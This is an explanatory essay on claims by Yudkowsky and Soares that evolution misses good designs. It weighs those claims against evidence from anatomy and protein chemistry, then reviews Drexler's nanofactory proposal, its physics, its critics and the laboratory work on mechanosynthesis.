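Their best-known example is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the voice box. It runs down from the brain inside a larger nerve, the vagus, loops under an artery in the chest or at the base of the neck, and climbs back up to the throat. In fish, the equivalent nerve runs straight to the gills. When the descendants of fish evolved necks, the artery ended up far below the throat and the nerve stretched with it. In a giraffe the nerve is about 15 feet (4.6 metres) long, and Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that signals take ten to twenty times longer than they need to. Animals with shorter necks have the same layout. *Functional vagotopy in the cervical vagus nerve of the domestic pig* found that the left recurrent nerve averaged 15.5 centimetres from the vagus to the muscle, while a neighbouring nerve that goes straight to the voice box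 averaged 3.9.

The nerve sends small branches to the windpipe and gullet along its detour, but short separate nerves could supply them. Some people also manage without the detour. *A functional assessment of anatomical variants of the recurrent laryngeal nerve* describes a 34-year-old woman, in surgery for a goitre, whose right-hand nerve ran directly to the larynx. It was the only one of 120 nerves on that side to do so.

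This variant complicates the claim that a giraffe would need a handful of simultaneous genetic changes to get a shorter nerve. A single developmental accident is enough, because the right-hand nerve runs straight when the artery it normally loops under grows from a different place. But the misplaced artery usually passes behind the gullet, where it can make swallowing difficult. The gain would also be small, since a signal travelling at a typical 50 metres a second covers the giraffe's whole nerve in less than a tenth of a second. The loop is excellent evidence that anatomy preserves its history, but it doesn't show that evolution missed a large improvement.

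### The backwards retina

In vertebrate eyes, light passes through layers of nerve cells before it reaches the light-detecting cells. The nerve fibres leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. The octopus has its light-detecting cells in front and has no blind spot. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the more sensible design, which the octopus got by chance. In *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina* (2023), the biologist Nathan Lents also counts the vertebrate layout as a flaw, but he grants that vertebrate retinas are in many ways more advanced than those of octopuses and their relatives.

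But vision scientists have found advantages in the inverted retina. In *Space-saving advantage of an inverted retina*, Kröger and Biehlmaier (2009) accept that the overlying tissue scatters some light and blurs the image, but argue that the arrangement saves room, especially in small eyes, because the nerve cells take up space inside the eyeball that would otherwise contain only clear jelly. In *Is our retina really upside down?*, Baden and Nilsson (2023) go further, arguing that the inverted design offers many benefits that vertebrates might never have exploited had they started the other way round.

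The tissue in front of the detectors also does less harm than its position suggests. Long support cells called Müller glia run through the retina and guide yellow-green light directly to the cones, the cells responsible for colour vision. One of the researchers described in Scientific American how his team shone light of 27 colours through guinea pig retinas while scanning them with a microscope. The light gathered into narrow columns that ran from the entrance of the retina towards the cones, rather than scattering evenly.

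The octopus eye is not directly comparable to the vertebrate eye. Its retina consists mainly of light detectors, as *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* explains, and the fibres lead straight to large brain lobes that process the image. A vertebrate retina does the first stage of this processing itself, so it has to fit in more tissue.

Recent work on birds is better evidence that the layout has a drawback. Bird retinas contain no blood vessels, which leaves the light a clear path. According to Quanta Magazine's *How the Bird Eye Was Pushed to an Evolutionary Extreme* (2026), about half of the retina lives permanently without oxygen as a result, and this inner part takes in 2.5 times as much glucose as other parts of the bird's brain. According to the University of Oldenburg's *Birds' retinas function without oxygen*, breaking down sugar without oxygen yields about fifteen times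 less energy per molecule. If the nerve cells lay behind the detectors, blood vessels could feed them without blocking any light. Birds seem to have kept the inherited layout and worked around it by using far more sugar, as would be expected from a search by small changes. But nobody has shown that an eye built the other way, with the same processing and the same size, would be better overall.

### The rarity of wheels

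Freely rotating wheels look like a purer case of a design that evolution rarely reaches, because engineers find them simple and very useful. Yudkowsky and Soares count only three independent origins in the history of life: ATP synthase, the rotating tail (flagellum) of bacteria, and the similar tail of archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. Yudkowsky's explanation is that a wheel and its bearing are each useless without the other.

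Large animals have other reasons to lack wheels. A wheel of living tissue would need blood vessels and nerves, which would twist as it turned, and legs work better on rough ground. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that some of the most agile modern robots have wheels on the ends of their legs. But an animal would have to grow its own replacement wheels, while those robots get theirs from a factory.

The supply problem disappears at the molecular scale, since a single protein complex has no blood vessels to twist. But a small number of origins doesn't prove that rotation is hard to evolve. Almost every living thing inherited ATP synthase or a close relative of it, and a clumsy new rotor would have to compete with one that already works very well. Cells also don't need wheels for most jobs, because small molecules diffuse through water and motors like kinesin carry bigger loads. The count of origins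 may also be too low, since structural studies published in 2020 suggest that the small units that drive the bacterial flagellum are themselves rotary motors.

Besides, evolution did produce these rotors, including their bearings. One hypothesis is that ATP synthase formed from a ring-shaped protein that handled DNA or RNA and a separate channel in the cell membrane, each with its own earlier use. If so, the wheel and the bearing could have evolved independently before they were combined.

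Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about nanotechnology. They think evolution would be unlikely to produce an arm that could position single atoms, even if one were easy to build, because the arm would have no use until it was complete. But a crude arm can be useful. Several enzyme complexes have a flexible arm that swings a half-finished molecule from one reaction site to the next. Although these arms fall far short of a programmable manipulator, which no known organism has, they show that the useful steps may start closer to such a machine than the argument assumes.

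### The dispute over covalent bonds

In Yudkowsky's view, proteins are weak because strong alternatives are harder to evolve from. Weak forces hold a protein in its folded shape, so a small mutation often produces a slightly different shape that still does roughly the same job. This gives selection many similar variants to act on. In a structure held rigidly by strong bonds, he argues, a random change would less often produce anything useful, and evolution would take far too long to make progress.

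He had long put the contrast more bluntly, saying that biology relies on something like static cling while human technology uses covalent and metallic bonds. In December 2023 a physicist who writes as titotal objected that this is false. Covalent bonds run the whole length of every protein chain. By titotal's rough count, about 90 per cent of the bonds in a typical folded sheet are covalent and the rest are hydrogen bonds. Some proteins, such as the keratin in nails and horn, also have covalent links between their folds.

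Yudkowsky replied that a structure is only as strong as its weakest link. Steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He agreed that, because of lignin, a polymer in wood, his line about biology using only ionic bonds and static cling was badly put, and he said he would stop using it. He also acknowledged that the individual ionic bonds in bone are about as strong as the bonds in diamond, and said bone is weak mainly because of its irregular structure and internal fault lines.

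Titotal was right about the chemistry, and Yudkowsky was right that counting bonds doesn't settle how a material fails. But the weakest-link rule has a limit, which an organic chemist raised with titotal. In fibres such as collagen, covalent chains run in the direction of the load, and each has weak contacts with its neighbours along its whole length. A hydrogen bond has roughly a thirtieth of the energy of a carbon-carbon bond. If the contacts share the load, a chain with many more than thirty of them will snap before it slides out, because together they are stronger than a single covalent bond.

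An experiment with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete, gives some support to the explanation that weakness helps evolution. According to Caltech, researchers evolved 40 pairs of these organisms, with one member of each pair at a low mutation rate and the other at a high one. In 12 pairs, the low-mutation type ended up copying itself about one and a half times as fast as its partner. But when these 12 pairs competed at high enough mutation rates, the slower type always won because its design tolerated errors better. So evolution can favour a robust design over a faster one. The experiment involved no chemistry, however, so it doesn't show whether evolution favoured protein over some stiffer material for that reason.

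Heat-loving microbes are a problem for a strong version of the claim. Some of them grow at around 120 °C, with proteins made of the same amino acids as those of other organisms. Evolution evidently can make sturdier proteins when survival depends on them, and chemists, now with help from AI, can design sturdier ones still. Ordinary proteins may be only modestly stable simply because selection stops improving a fold once it is stable enough. Biology also produces some hard materials. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why no animal grows iron-plated hide, and one snail that lives at deep-sea vents comes close, with scales of iron sulfide on its foot. Diamond is a better example of a material that biology lacks. In the 2023 exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that enzymes might be able to make it if three things went right at once, but nobody has shown that any set of enzymes could.

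### The uses of weak bonds

The best reply to Yudkowsky's account is that cells need weak bonds to function, whatever role those bonds played in evolution. In DNA, the clearest example, strong bonds run along each strand and weak ones join the two strands, so a cell can unzip the molecule to copy it. If covalent bonds joined the strands, the information would be safe but very hard to read. Chemotherapy drugs such as cisplatin block copying by attaching to DNA with covalent bonds, sometimes linking its two strands.

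Enzymes need weak bonds so that they can release their products. A crude estimate assumes that a molecule makes 10¹³ attempts a second to escape. An enzyme that binds its product with an energy of 20 kT would then release it after about 50 microseconds, while one that binds it with 40 kT would take about six and a half hours. At 120 kT, about the strength of a carbon-carbon bond, the product would never come off by itself. Weak bonds also let many proteins work by changing shape, as haemoglobin does when it picks up oxygen in the lungs and releases it elsewhere.

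Self-assembly also depends on weak bonds. When two parts of a virus shell or a protein fibre meet at the wrong angle, the few contacts between them soon break, and the parts separate and can rejoin. A correct fit lasts because it makes many contacts. If parts bonded covalently on first contact, most mistakes would be permanent. A protein that unfolds in mild heat can often refold when it cools, because the chain remains intact.

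Cells carry out repairs by replacing whole parts. They constantly break down damaged proteins and use the amino acids to make new ones. This is fairly easy because the same kind of bond joins all the amino acids, and enzymes can use water to split it. A broken piece of diamond has no similar bonds where it can easily be split into reusable parts. The organic chemist who commented on the dispute thought that recycling it would mean taking it apart atom by atom, which would require much more energy.

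Stiffness can still be useful in a molecular machine. The same chemist noted that some small catalysts are covalently bonded throughout, and that a stiffer catalyst can be more active if no rigid part gets in the way of the reacting molecules. Oil refineries depend on zeolites, which are rigid, porous mineral crystals. But a designer who gives up weak bonds has to replace what they do. The machine needs a powered mechanism to pull products off its tools, a way to place every part correctly the first time, and some plan for parts that break. Each of these adds size, energy use and new ways to fail, so a fair comparison has to be between the complete stiff machine and the complete cell.

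### Reading the absence of a design

Organisms would lack an excellent molecular machine if no chain of useful steps led to it. They would also lack one that was brittle, slow to build or impossible to repair. A machine's absence is about equally likely in both cases, so it does little to show which one applies. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly claim to have answered the objection that anything worth having would already have evolved. Transistors are also a counterexample, since they switch far faster than neurons and no organism has evolved them. It takes physics and experiments to find out whether a particular unevolved machine would be any good.

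Evolution's limits also don't settle how hard such a machine would be to find. In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky compares evolution with a programmer who designs a mechanism of a hundred interdependent parts in one afternoon. Foresight does let engineers make a part that is useless until another part is added, and keep working on a prototype that fails. But the programmer also has a computer built so that each instruction does the same thing every time. Molecules in water are much harder to predict, because every part can stick to or react with the others. Evolution worked without prediction, by testing variants in something like 10⁴⁰ living cells. A designer looking for molecules those tests could not reach has to predict which ones are worth making.

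## How a nanofactory is supposed to work, and the objections

The most detailed plan for replacing the cell's soft machinery is in *Nanosystems*, which Drexler developed from his doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). The book describes a desktop factory weighing about a kilogram. According to the summary in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the factory takes in a solution of small organic molecules and about an hour later delivers a solid object that weighs around a kilogram and is some 20 centimetres across. The object is made of diamondoid, which in this literature means any stiff solid with a dense network of covalent bonds.

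### From feedstock to product

The factory begins by purifying its feedstock, because a stray molecule of water or oxygen could react with a tool and ruin it. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler proposes wheels set into the factory wall, with pockets around the rim shaped to fit one kind of molecule. A pocket picks up a molecule from the solution, the wheel turns, and a rod pushes the molecule out on the inner side. Some wrong molecules will get through, so the wheels work in series. If each wheel lets through one contaminant in a thousand, five in a row let through one in 10¹⁵.

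Next the factory attaches each molecule to a tool and strips it down to a reactive fragment, such as a carbon atom with an unused bond. In a flask, the fragment would react with whatever it hit first. The factory contains no liquid or air, so the fragment touches only the spot the machine presses it against. Making chemical bonds at chosen places by mechanically positioning the reacting parts is called mechanosynthesis.

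Mills place most of the molecular fragments, and each mill repeats a single operation. One belt carries identical tools past identical workpieces on another belt, and each tool presses its fragment onto a workpiece as they meet. Computer-controlled arms do the less repetitive work, and Drexler expected each arm to complete about a million operations a second.

Even at that rate, one arm would take far too long to build anything visible. Chris Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* estimates that a single device would need more than a billion years to make a gram of product. Vast numbers of machines therefore have to work in parallel, and the factory has to combine what they make. In Drexler's design, mills make blocks between a tenth of a micron and a micron wide, and arms join these into larger blocks. The whole process takes ten stages, each with bigger and slower machines than the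 last. Phoenix's design, also described in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, joins eight blocks 200 nanometres wide into one twice as wide, then joins eight of those, and so on. Nineteen such steps would give a block 10 centimetres wide.

If the time a joining step takes is proportional to the width of the block, each of Phoenix's stages takes twice as long as the one before. All the earlier stages together therefore take no longer than the last one.

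Making diamondoid this way releases energy, because the factory in effect burns the hydrogen in its feedstock. Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* reports Drexler's estimate that making a kilogram of product yields about 15 megajoules of usable energy. The mills, rotors and computers turn 3 megajoules of this into heat, leaving 12. A factory making a kilogram an hour would therefore give off about 830 watts of heat, as much as a small electric heater, and produce 3.3 kilowatts of surplus power. Freitas notes that joining small blocks into bigger ones uses energy, so the surplus from a finished product would be smaller.

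Heat removal is not a serious problem at this scale. Drexler's design pumps coolant through channels that branch like blood vessels, and he calculated that it could carry 100,000 watts out of a cubic centimetre. The desktop factory would need to shed less than one watt per gram.

### Can a tool tip hold still?

Heat makes every atom in the factory vibrate, including those in the tools. Quantum mechanics also makes positions uncertain, but thermal vibration matters far more for parts of this size at room temperature, according to the reference work AccessScience. The question is how far a tool's tip strays from its intended position.

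The tip behaves like a weight on a spring. If the spring has stiffness kₛ, then holding the tip a distance x from its resting point takes an energy of ½kₛx². Heat keeps the average of this energy at ½kT, so the typical displacement is

σ = √(kT/kₛ)

At room temperature kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, which scanning probe microscopes can reach, σ is 0.02 nanometres. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is 0.15 nanometres long, so the tip typically wobbles by about an eighth of a bond length.

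Errors come from rare, much larger displacements. The probability of a displacement d falls off as exp(−kₛd²/2kT). If the tip has to stray a full bond length in one particular direction to bond to the wrong atom, the chance of finding it that far out at a given moment is about one in 12 trillion. If half a bond length is enough, the chance rises to one in 9,000. A tip held four times as stiffly wobbles half as much, which brings the chance in the second case back to one in 12 trillion.

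So the error rate depends very strongly on stiffness and on the layout of the reaction site, which is why Drexler's arms are short and thick. A solid diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 30 thick, clamped at one end, has a sideways stiffness of roughly 120 newtons per metre at the other. A working arm would be less stiff because it has joints and hollow parts. A protein rod of the same size would have a stiffness below 1 newton per metre, and its end would wobble by about 0.1 nanometres, two thirds of a bond length.

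Small errors in placing atoms don't accumulate as they do in ordinary machining. Phoenix points out in Semiconductor Digest's *Making sense of the molecular machine shop* that a covalent bond either forms or doesn't, and once it forms, it pulls the atoms to the right distance. The only errors that matter are bonds that form in the wrong place or not at all.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes the smallest system in Drexler's book, an assembler with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, which can tolerate one error in 10⁸ operations. If each atom takes one operation, about four in five copies would have no errors at that rate. Drexler expected mature systems to make one error in 10¹⁵ operations. A cubic micron of diamond has about 176 billion atoms, so at the mature rate only one block of that size in several thousand would contain any flaw, and the factory could test blocks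 and discard the bad ones. At one error in 10⁸, every block would contain well over a thousand flaws.

A kilogram of carbon has 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so even at the mature error rate, a kilogram of product would contain some 50 billion misplaced atoms. A large object therefore can't be literally "atomically precise", and its designers would have to include enough spare parts for it to work despite the errors.

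Drexler's rule of thumb for reaching such rates, given in a Nanowerk article (2013), is that energy barriers above about 50 kT should block unwanted changes. At 10¹³ attempts a second, each with a chance e⁻⁵⁰ of crossing the barrier, the probability of a crossing during a microsecond operation is about 2 in 10¹⁵, close to the mature error rate. But with the same barrier, a part that has to stay in place permanently would fail about once in 16 years. A factory with trillions of parts would need much higher barriers for the permanent ones, and covalent bonds provide them.

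### Speed and growth

Small machines can work quickly because their parts travel shorter distances. A robot arm a metre long that moves at a metre a second takes about a second to make a sweep. An arm 100 nanometres long moving at the same speed takes a ten-millionth of a second, so it could move somewhat more slowly and still perform Drexler's million operations a second.

This makes copying in an hour look easy on paper. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) gives the arm's size as 4 million atoms, so an arm that places one atom per operation would place as many atoms as it contains in about four seconds. J. Storrs Hall, deliberately looking for an extreme case, calculated that a mill could take a thousandth of a second to produce as many parts as it contains. Most of the hour in Drexler's design goes on everything else a factory needs, including the larger machines that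 join blocks. Drexler's more cautious claim is that production systems could double in under 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. Both the one-hour and 2.8-hour figures assume that the factory can make every kind of part it contains.

If one replicator weighs a picogram (a trillionth of a gram) and the population doubles every hour, the population reaches a gram in 40 hours and a tonne in 60, because 2⁶⁰ is about 10¹⁸. Reaching a tonne takes a week if the population doubles every 2.8 hours, and two months if it doubles once a day. Showing that the machines would run three times slower therefore changes little. The assumption that materials and energy keep up with the growth matters more.

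Machines that live on sunlight and air, as *If Anyone Builds It* proposes, could not keep doubling every hour for long. Splitting carbon dioxide into carbon and oxygen takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. To grow from one tonne of carbon to two in an hour, the machines would need about 9 megawatts, which is all the full sunlight falling on 9,000 square metres. They would also need all the carbon dioxide in nearly 5 million cubic metres of air. Twenty hours later, they would need over 9,000 square kilometres of sunlit surface, half of it newly colonised within the hour. At night they could not grow without stored energy.

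Factories running on fuel avoid the need for land, but somebody has to make and deliver the fuel, and their heat output grows as they multiply. A million tonnes of Drexler's factories, running at full rate, would give off about 830 gigawatts of heat, roughly a quarter of the world's average electricity use. Bacteria double faster than any of these designs and run out of food within hours. The hourly figure therefore matters mainly for getting from one machine to a useful quantity, and is little help in predicting how far growth would go.

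Freitas calculated that airborne replicators could block out the sunlight in less than three days. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a middling estimate because some of his assumptions were too cautious and others too generous. They think the true minimum could be three hours or thirty days. According to Rintamaki, Freitas also argued that the heat from such an outbreak would make it easy to detect.

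Drexler has moved away from free-living replicators. In a paper announced in *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), he accepted that physics allows them but argued that large-scale manufacturing does not need them. A factory fixed to a desk and supplied with purified chemicals cannot gather its own raw materials, but it can still make another factory, so the growth calculation holds as long as someone keeps supplying the chemicals.

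### Starting from ribosomes

Nobody can make the first diamondoid arm without a machine that already places atoms. *Nanosystems* therefore works backwards from the finished factory, through simpler and softer machines, to something a chemist could start on today. That starting point is protein, because ribosomes can already be programmed to make it. An engineer designs a protein on a computer, orders the gene and puts it into bacteria, whose ribosomes make the protein. The protein folds by itself and can stick to other designed proteins to form a larger device.

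GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review by a charity evaluator, describes the kind of device Drexler had in mind. It resembles a 3D printer made of biological molecules and floating in solution. Light-controlled molecular motors move its head along three axes in steps of about a nanometre. The head removes protective chemical groups from chosen spots on a surface, and building blocks from the solution then attach there. Heat makes the device too floppy to place small molecules, so it uses larger blocks, which need less accuracy.

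Drexler (2015), in *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, argues that an early printer could also speed up research, because programmable positioning would allow fast experimental cycles and support a widening range of chemistry. The next machines would use stiffer materials but still work in liquid. Later ones would have a sealed, dry interior in which reactive tools survive, and could start to make diamondoid. The 20-million-atom assembler belongs at this stage.

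Enzymes show that soft machines can do precise chemistry. They hold the reacting molecules in a close-fitting pocket, so it doesn't matter much if the rest of the protein wobbles. But a printer has to reach many different places and can't surround each one with a pocket.

The weakest part of the proposal is the change from wet protein to dry diamondoid. Water would destroy the most reactive tools, yet the machines that build the first dry chamber have to work in water or some other liquid. The physicist Richard Jones, who favours the soft approach, told GiveWell that he doubted anyone could use soft machines to develop hard ones. His objection is to the route, so a nanofactory could be physically possible even if he is right. On timing, Drexler and Phoenix told GiveWell that a decade might be enough, given substantial investment and agreement on a path. The other specialists GiveWell interviewed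 thought advanced versions were further off.

### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule C₆₀, argued in the September 2001 issue of Scientific American that mechanosynthesis could not work. Drexler's *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001) appeared in the same issue. Smalley said that a chemical reaction involves about ten atoms, and a machine would have to control all of them at once. The fingers needed to do this are also made of atoms, so they would not all fit in a space a nanometre wide. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His other objection, "sticky fingers", was that an atom would bond to the manipulator and could not be released.

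Drexler replied to the first objection that a tool doesn't need a separate finger for each atom. The atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place, so a tool can bring two molecules together in the right orientation and let them react. According to Rintamaki, the working end of such a tool has about three atoms. Enzymes also guide reactions without holding every atom individually.

Whether a fragment sticks to the tool depends on the choice of bonds. If it bonds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool, it will stay behind when the tool withdraws. If the difference is 1 electronvolt, about 39 kT at room temperature, the chance that thermal motion keeps the fragment on the tool is around one in 10¹⁷. At 0.3 electronvolts the chance is one in 100,000, which is too high for a large product. A designer therefore has to find a tool for each kind of bond that holds the fragment firmly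 in transit and releases it on contact with the workpiece, and then find a way to reload the tool.

By the time Drexler and Smalley debated in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003, Smalley had changed his objection. He accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler replied that the mature factory would use neither enzymes nor liquid. Smalley thought this ignored how subtle real chemistry is, and complained that talk of runaway replicators was frightening children.

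Smalley originally objected that no tool could work, so a single working tool is enough to refute him, and experimenters have since made and broken individual bonds with microscope tips. His later objection survives in a weaker form, since nobody has demonstrated a complete set of tools for building a useful machine. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* notes that Drexler never denied that a factory would need many reactions and specialised tools. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate, but nobody GiveWell interviewed suggested that it had settled whether the technology is feasible.

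### Heat, sticky surfaces and friction

*Soft Machines* (Jones, 2004) accepts that molecular machines are possible, since cells are full of them, but argues that engineers would do better to copy biology's methods than to shrink gears and bearings. Constant thermal motion and sticky surfaces hinder small rigid machinery, whereas cells use the motion to carry materials by diffusion and the stickiness to assemble their parts.

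The stiffness calculation answers part of his point about heat. A rigid tip can hold still enough, as microscope tips do at room temperature. But bearings and gears must also stay aligned, and a shaft that fits its sleeve to within a fraction of an atom's width leaves no margin for design error.

Surface forces are very large at this scale. By a standard estimate, two flat diamond faces 10 nanometres square and 0.3 nanometres apart attract with an energy of about 2,000 kT, so heat would never separate them. Drexler's bearings avoid the problem because their surfaces stay together as they turn. The attraction resists turning only if it varies during the rotation. This variation nearly cancels if the atoms on the two surfaces have different spacings, because the bumps on one surface then don't line up with the hollows on the other. Parts that must touch and then come apart, such as grippers,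 still need small contact areas or a strong pull to separate them.

Bare surfaces also change shape. Jones pointed out that on a tiny sphere of diamond, the outer one or two layers of carbon rearrange into graphite. Capping the surface with hydrogen prevents this in at least some cases. Adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice covered in hydrogen, melts at 270 °C and crystallises again unchanged. Such rearrangement rules out some shapes, and designers would have to check each new part for it by calculation or experiment.

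Friction is harder to dismiss. A kilogram of diamond parts 100 nanometres across has about 17,000 square metres of surface, so a tiny loss on each sliding face adds up. In Drexler's analysis, the drag in a bearing comes mostly from sound-like vibrations scattering off the moving surfaces. This drag falls as the parts slow down, and halving the speed cuts the power lost to about a quarter. If friction is higher than Drexler calculated, the factory could therefore run more slowly to avoid overheating. It would produce less, but it would still work unless the parts jammed or wore out.

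Jones has also asked how a factory could take in raw material for years without letting in contaminants that poison its tools. The proposed answer is a series of sorting wheels, but these work only if their pockets reject similar molecules as well as the design assumes. Rintamaki believes *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with Jones's points about positioning, mechanosynthesis and error correction. He is less sure of the whole factory, and says he will remain sceptical that it could make a large object until he sees one.

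### What the parts would be made of

In a 2023 essay, the pseudonymous writer bhauth criticized the materials and chemistry of self-copying machines that are supposed to outperform life. Metals are a poor choice for very small parts. In air, iron and aluminium form a layer of oxide a few nanometres thick, which would consume much of a gear 10 nanometres across. Gold resists corrosion, but its surface atoms move around even at room temperature, so fine shapes lose their detail.

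Diamond keeps its shape but is very hard to make. Manufacturers grow it under enormous pressure or from a hot gas of reactive carbon and hydrogen fragments. A tool reactive enough to do the same job at room temperature will also react with water, oxygen and any other tool it touches. A device that recognises a molecule, holds it, changes it and releases it does what an enzyme does, so a designer has to show why the mechanical version would be better.

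One reader of bhauth's essay agreed that all the physical challenges are real but was wary of concluding that nobody could overcome them. He suggested hybrid machines that use biological methods where those work best and rigid parts elsewhere. As an example of a rigid part, he imagined, without working out the chemistry, a tiny press that fills with carbon dioxide, clamps shut and opens to reveal a sheet of graphene, a layer of carbon one atom thick.

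Drexler's design seals the factory's moving parts in a vacuum, which would protect them from the corrosion that rules out bare iron parts in open air. The difficulty of making diamond would prove that no tool could make it only if every sufficiently reactive tool destroyed itself before it could be used, and nobody has shown that. The comparison with enzymes bears more on how useful a nanofactory would be than on whether one is possible. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who has worked on mechanosynthesis, told GiveWell that molecular manufacturing would be feasible only with a limited range of materials. Drexler's designs also use a limited range, so the two may disagree less than it seems.

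### The 2006 review

In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies examined Drexler's calculations as part of a review of federal nanotechnology research that Congress had requested. According to GiveWell, the committee's four pages on the subject identified no specific technical flaw. The committee still declined to rely on his numbers, writing that the range of reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It considered the work hard to evaluate because it fell outside the mainstream of both science, which normally tests what exists, and engineering, which normally designs what can soon be built.

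The error calculation shows how a prediction could be badly wrong even if the theory behind it is sound. Suppose a chemist calculates that a barrier is 50 kT high and it is really 40 kT. The difference is about a quarter of an electronvolt, and approximate methods of quantum chemistry are sometimes off by that much. But it raises the error rate by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A block of 176 billion atoms that would almost always have come out perfect now contains several misplaced atoms on average. Drexler argues that the real machine should do better than the calculated one because he chose pessimistic assumptions throughout, but those assumptions allow only for the uncertainties he knew about.

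The committee did not conclude that the factory is impossible, and its phrase "cannot be predicted" does not imply that building it would be either hard or easy. It recommended funding experiments to test the abstract models against real devices. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, was more dismissive, and said in its report that there was no evidence in peer-reviewed research that such machines could exist. GiveWell points out that the report's few pages on the subject seem to concern Drexler's earlier idea of small mobile assemblers, so it is unclear how far the criticism applies to a factory.

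## What laboratories have built so far

The scanning tunnelling microscope is the laboratory instrument that comes closest to a nanofactory's tools. Physicists at IBM in Zurich invented it in 1981. Its working part is a sharp metal needle, which a controller holds less than a nanometre above a conducting surface. When the controller applies a small voltage, electrons cross the gap even though classical physics says they lack the energy to do so, an effect physicists call tunnelling. The current falls with the width of the gap, d, in proportion to

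exp(−2κd)

where κ is about 11 per nanometre for a typical metal. Widening the gap by a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of an atom, cuts the current by almost nine tenths. As the needle sweeps across the surface, the controller raises and lowers it to keep the current constant. A record of its height gives a picture in which single atoms appear as bumps. The picture doesn't directly identify the atoms, because the current depends on how easily electrons flow as well as on height.

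The needle can also move atoms. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported sliding 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell the company's name. Xenon barely bonds to anything, so they worked at 4 K (−269 °C) to keep the atoms from drifting.

*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes how experimenters later learned to knock single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface with electrons from a microscope's needle. They then let in a gas that reacts only at the bare spots, and so made transistors whose working part is a single phosphorus atom. But the gas molecules land at random angles, and the method has achieved atomic precision with only a few elements.

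### A tool for placing carbon

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to build Drexler's kind of factory out of diamond. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, assemble complex structures, run many tools at once and finally build the factory. They did not keep to their schedule, and almost all the work was theoretical.

titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) explains one of their designs, a tool for placing two carbon atoms at a time. A small diamond-like cage holds the pair between two germanium atoms. The tool moves down until the pair bonds to a diamond surface, then pulls away. Bonding releases about 3 eV, so the first half is easy. Pulling away takes about 5 eV, which the machine can supply by force. The trouble is that the pair can come away with the tool, and by the calculated energies this is the more favourable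 outcome by about 1 eV. In simulations of the moving atoms, the germanium tool failed to leave the pair behind in four runs out of five, and a silicon version failed every time.

A later paper claimed that the germanium tool succeeded on every run of a better simulation. titotal, who works on nanoscale simulations, found it odd that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy arrangement. This can happen, though, because a bond under tension breaks when the pull exceeds the maximum force it can withstand, and a bond that takes more energy to break does not always withstand more force. A designer therefore has to calculate how the whole structure stretches, and two simulations of this tool gave opposite results.

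The calculations also showed that the tools could ruin one another. Two tools would fuse if their tips touched, and a tool that brushed against the side of another would strip hydrogen from it.

Only one experimental group joined the collaboration. Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham had argued in 2004 that even the basic reaction was "practically near-impossible", but he thought it worth trying. His team began in 2008, using an atomic force microscope, which senses the force on its needle. They gave up on diamond after ten months, with only a few poorly resolved images.

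Moriarty told titotal that the main difficulty was keeping the needle in good condition. On silicon, an experimenter can repair a damaged needle with a voltage pulse or by pressing it into the surface, which leaves fresh silicon on the end. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the needle to a metal sample, restore it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare, while heating silicon to about 1,200 °C reliably produces large flat areas. The team switched to silicon before anyone had tested the carbon-placing tool, and made a tiny mechanical switch that the needle could operate.

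In 2023 titotal judged the research "fairly dead", though he allowed that a new imaging technique might revive it. The field's journal articles supported him, but they left out most of its work. The chemist Damian Allis recalls in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* that papers on the subject stopped in 2011 and patent applications took their place. Allis works at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with funding from the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors of its main papers. The company released its first experimental preprint in August 2025.

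### Turning the microscope upside down

In an ordinary tunnelling microscope, nobody knows exactly which atoms are at the end of the needle, and they can change whenever it touches something. One of the two reacting parts is therefore unknown when the microscope is used for chemistry. Barrera and colleagues at CBN solved this problem by swapping the roles of needle and surface.

Researchers etch pyramids about 200 microns tall into a silicon chip and heat the chip to 1,200 °C for five minutes. The heat blunts each point into a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres wide, with its atoms in regular rows. This terrace is the workpiece, and it faces a flat silicon surface with tall molecules scattered across it. When the chip moves over one of these molecules, current flows through the molecule, which acts as the needle and produces an image of the terrace. Moving the chip to another molecule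 changes the needle, so the same spot can be inspected again with a different one.

Each molecule is also a tool. Its rigid body is adamantane, a cage of ten carbon atoms, with one carbon replaced by germanium. Three legs ending in oxygen attach the body to the silicon below, and two carbon atoms on top hold an iodine cap. The cap protects the tool until the experimenters need it, and removing it leaves a highly reactive carbon atom at the tip. The legs keep the tools apart so that they cannot spoil one another, as the earlier simulated tools would have.

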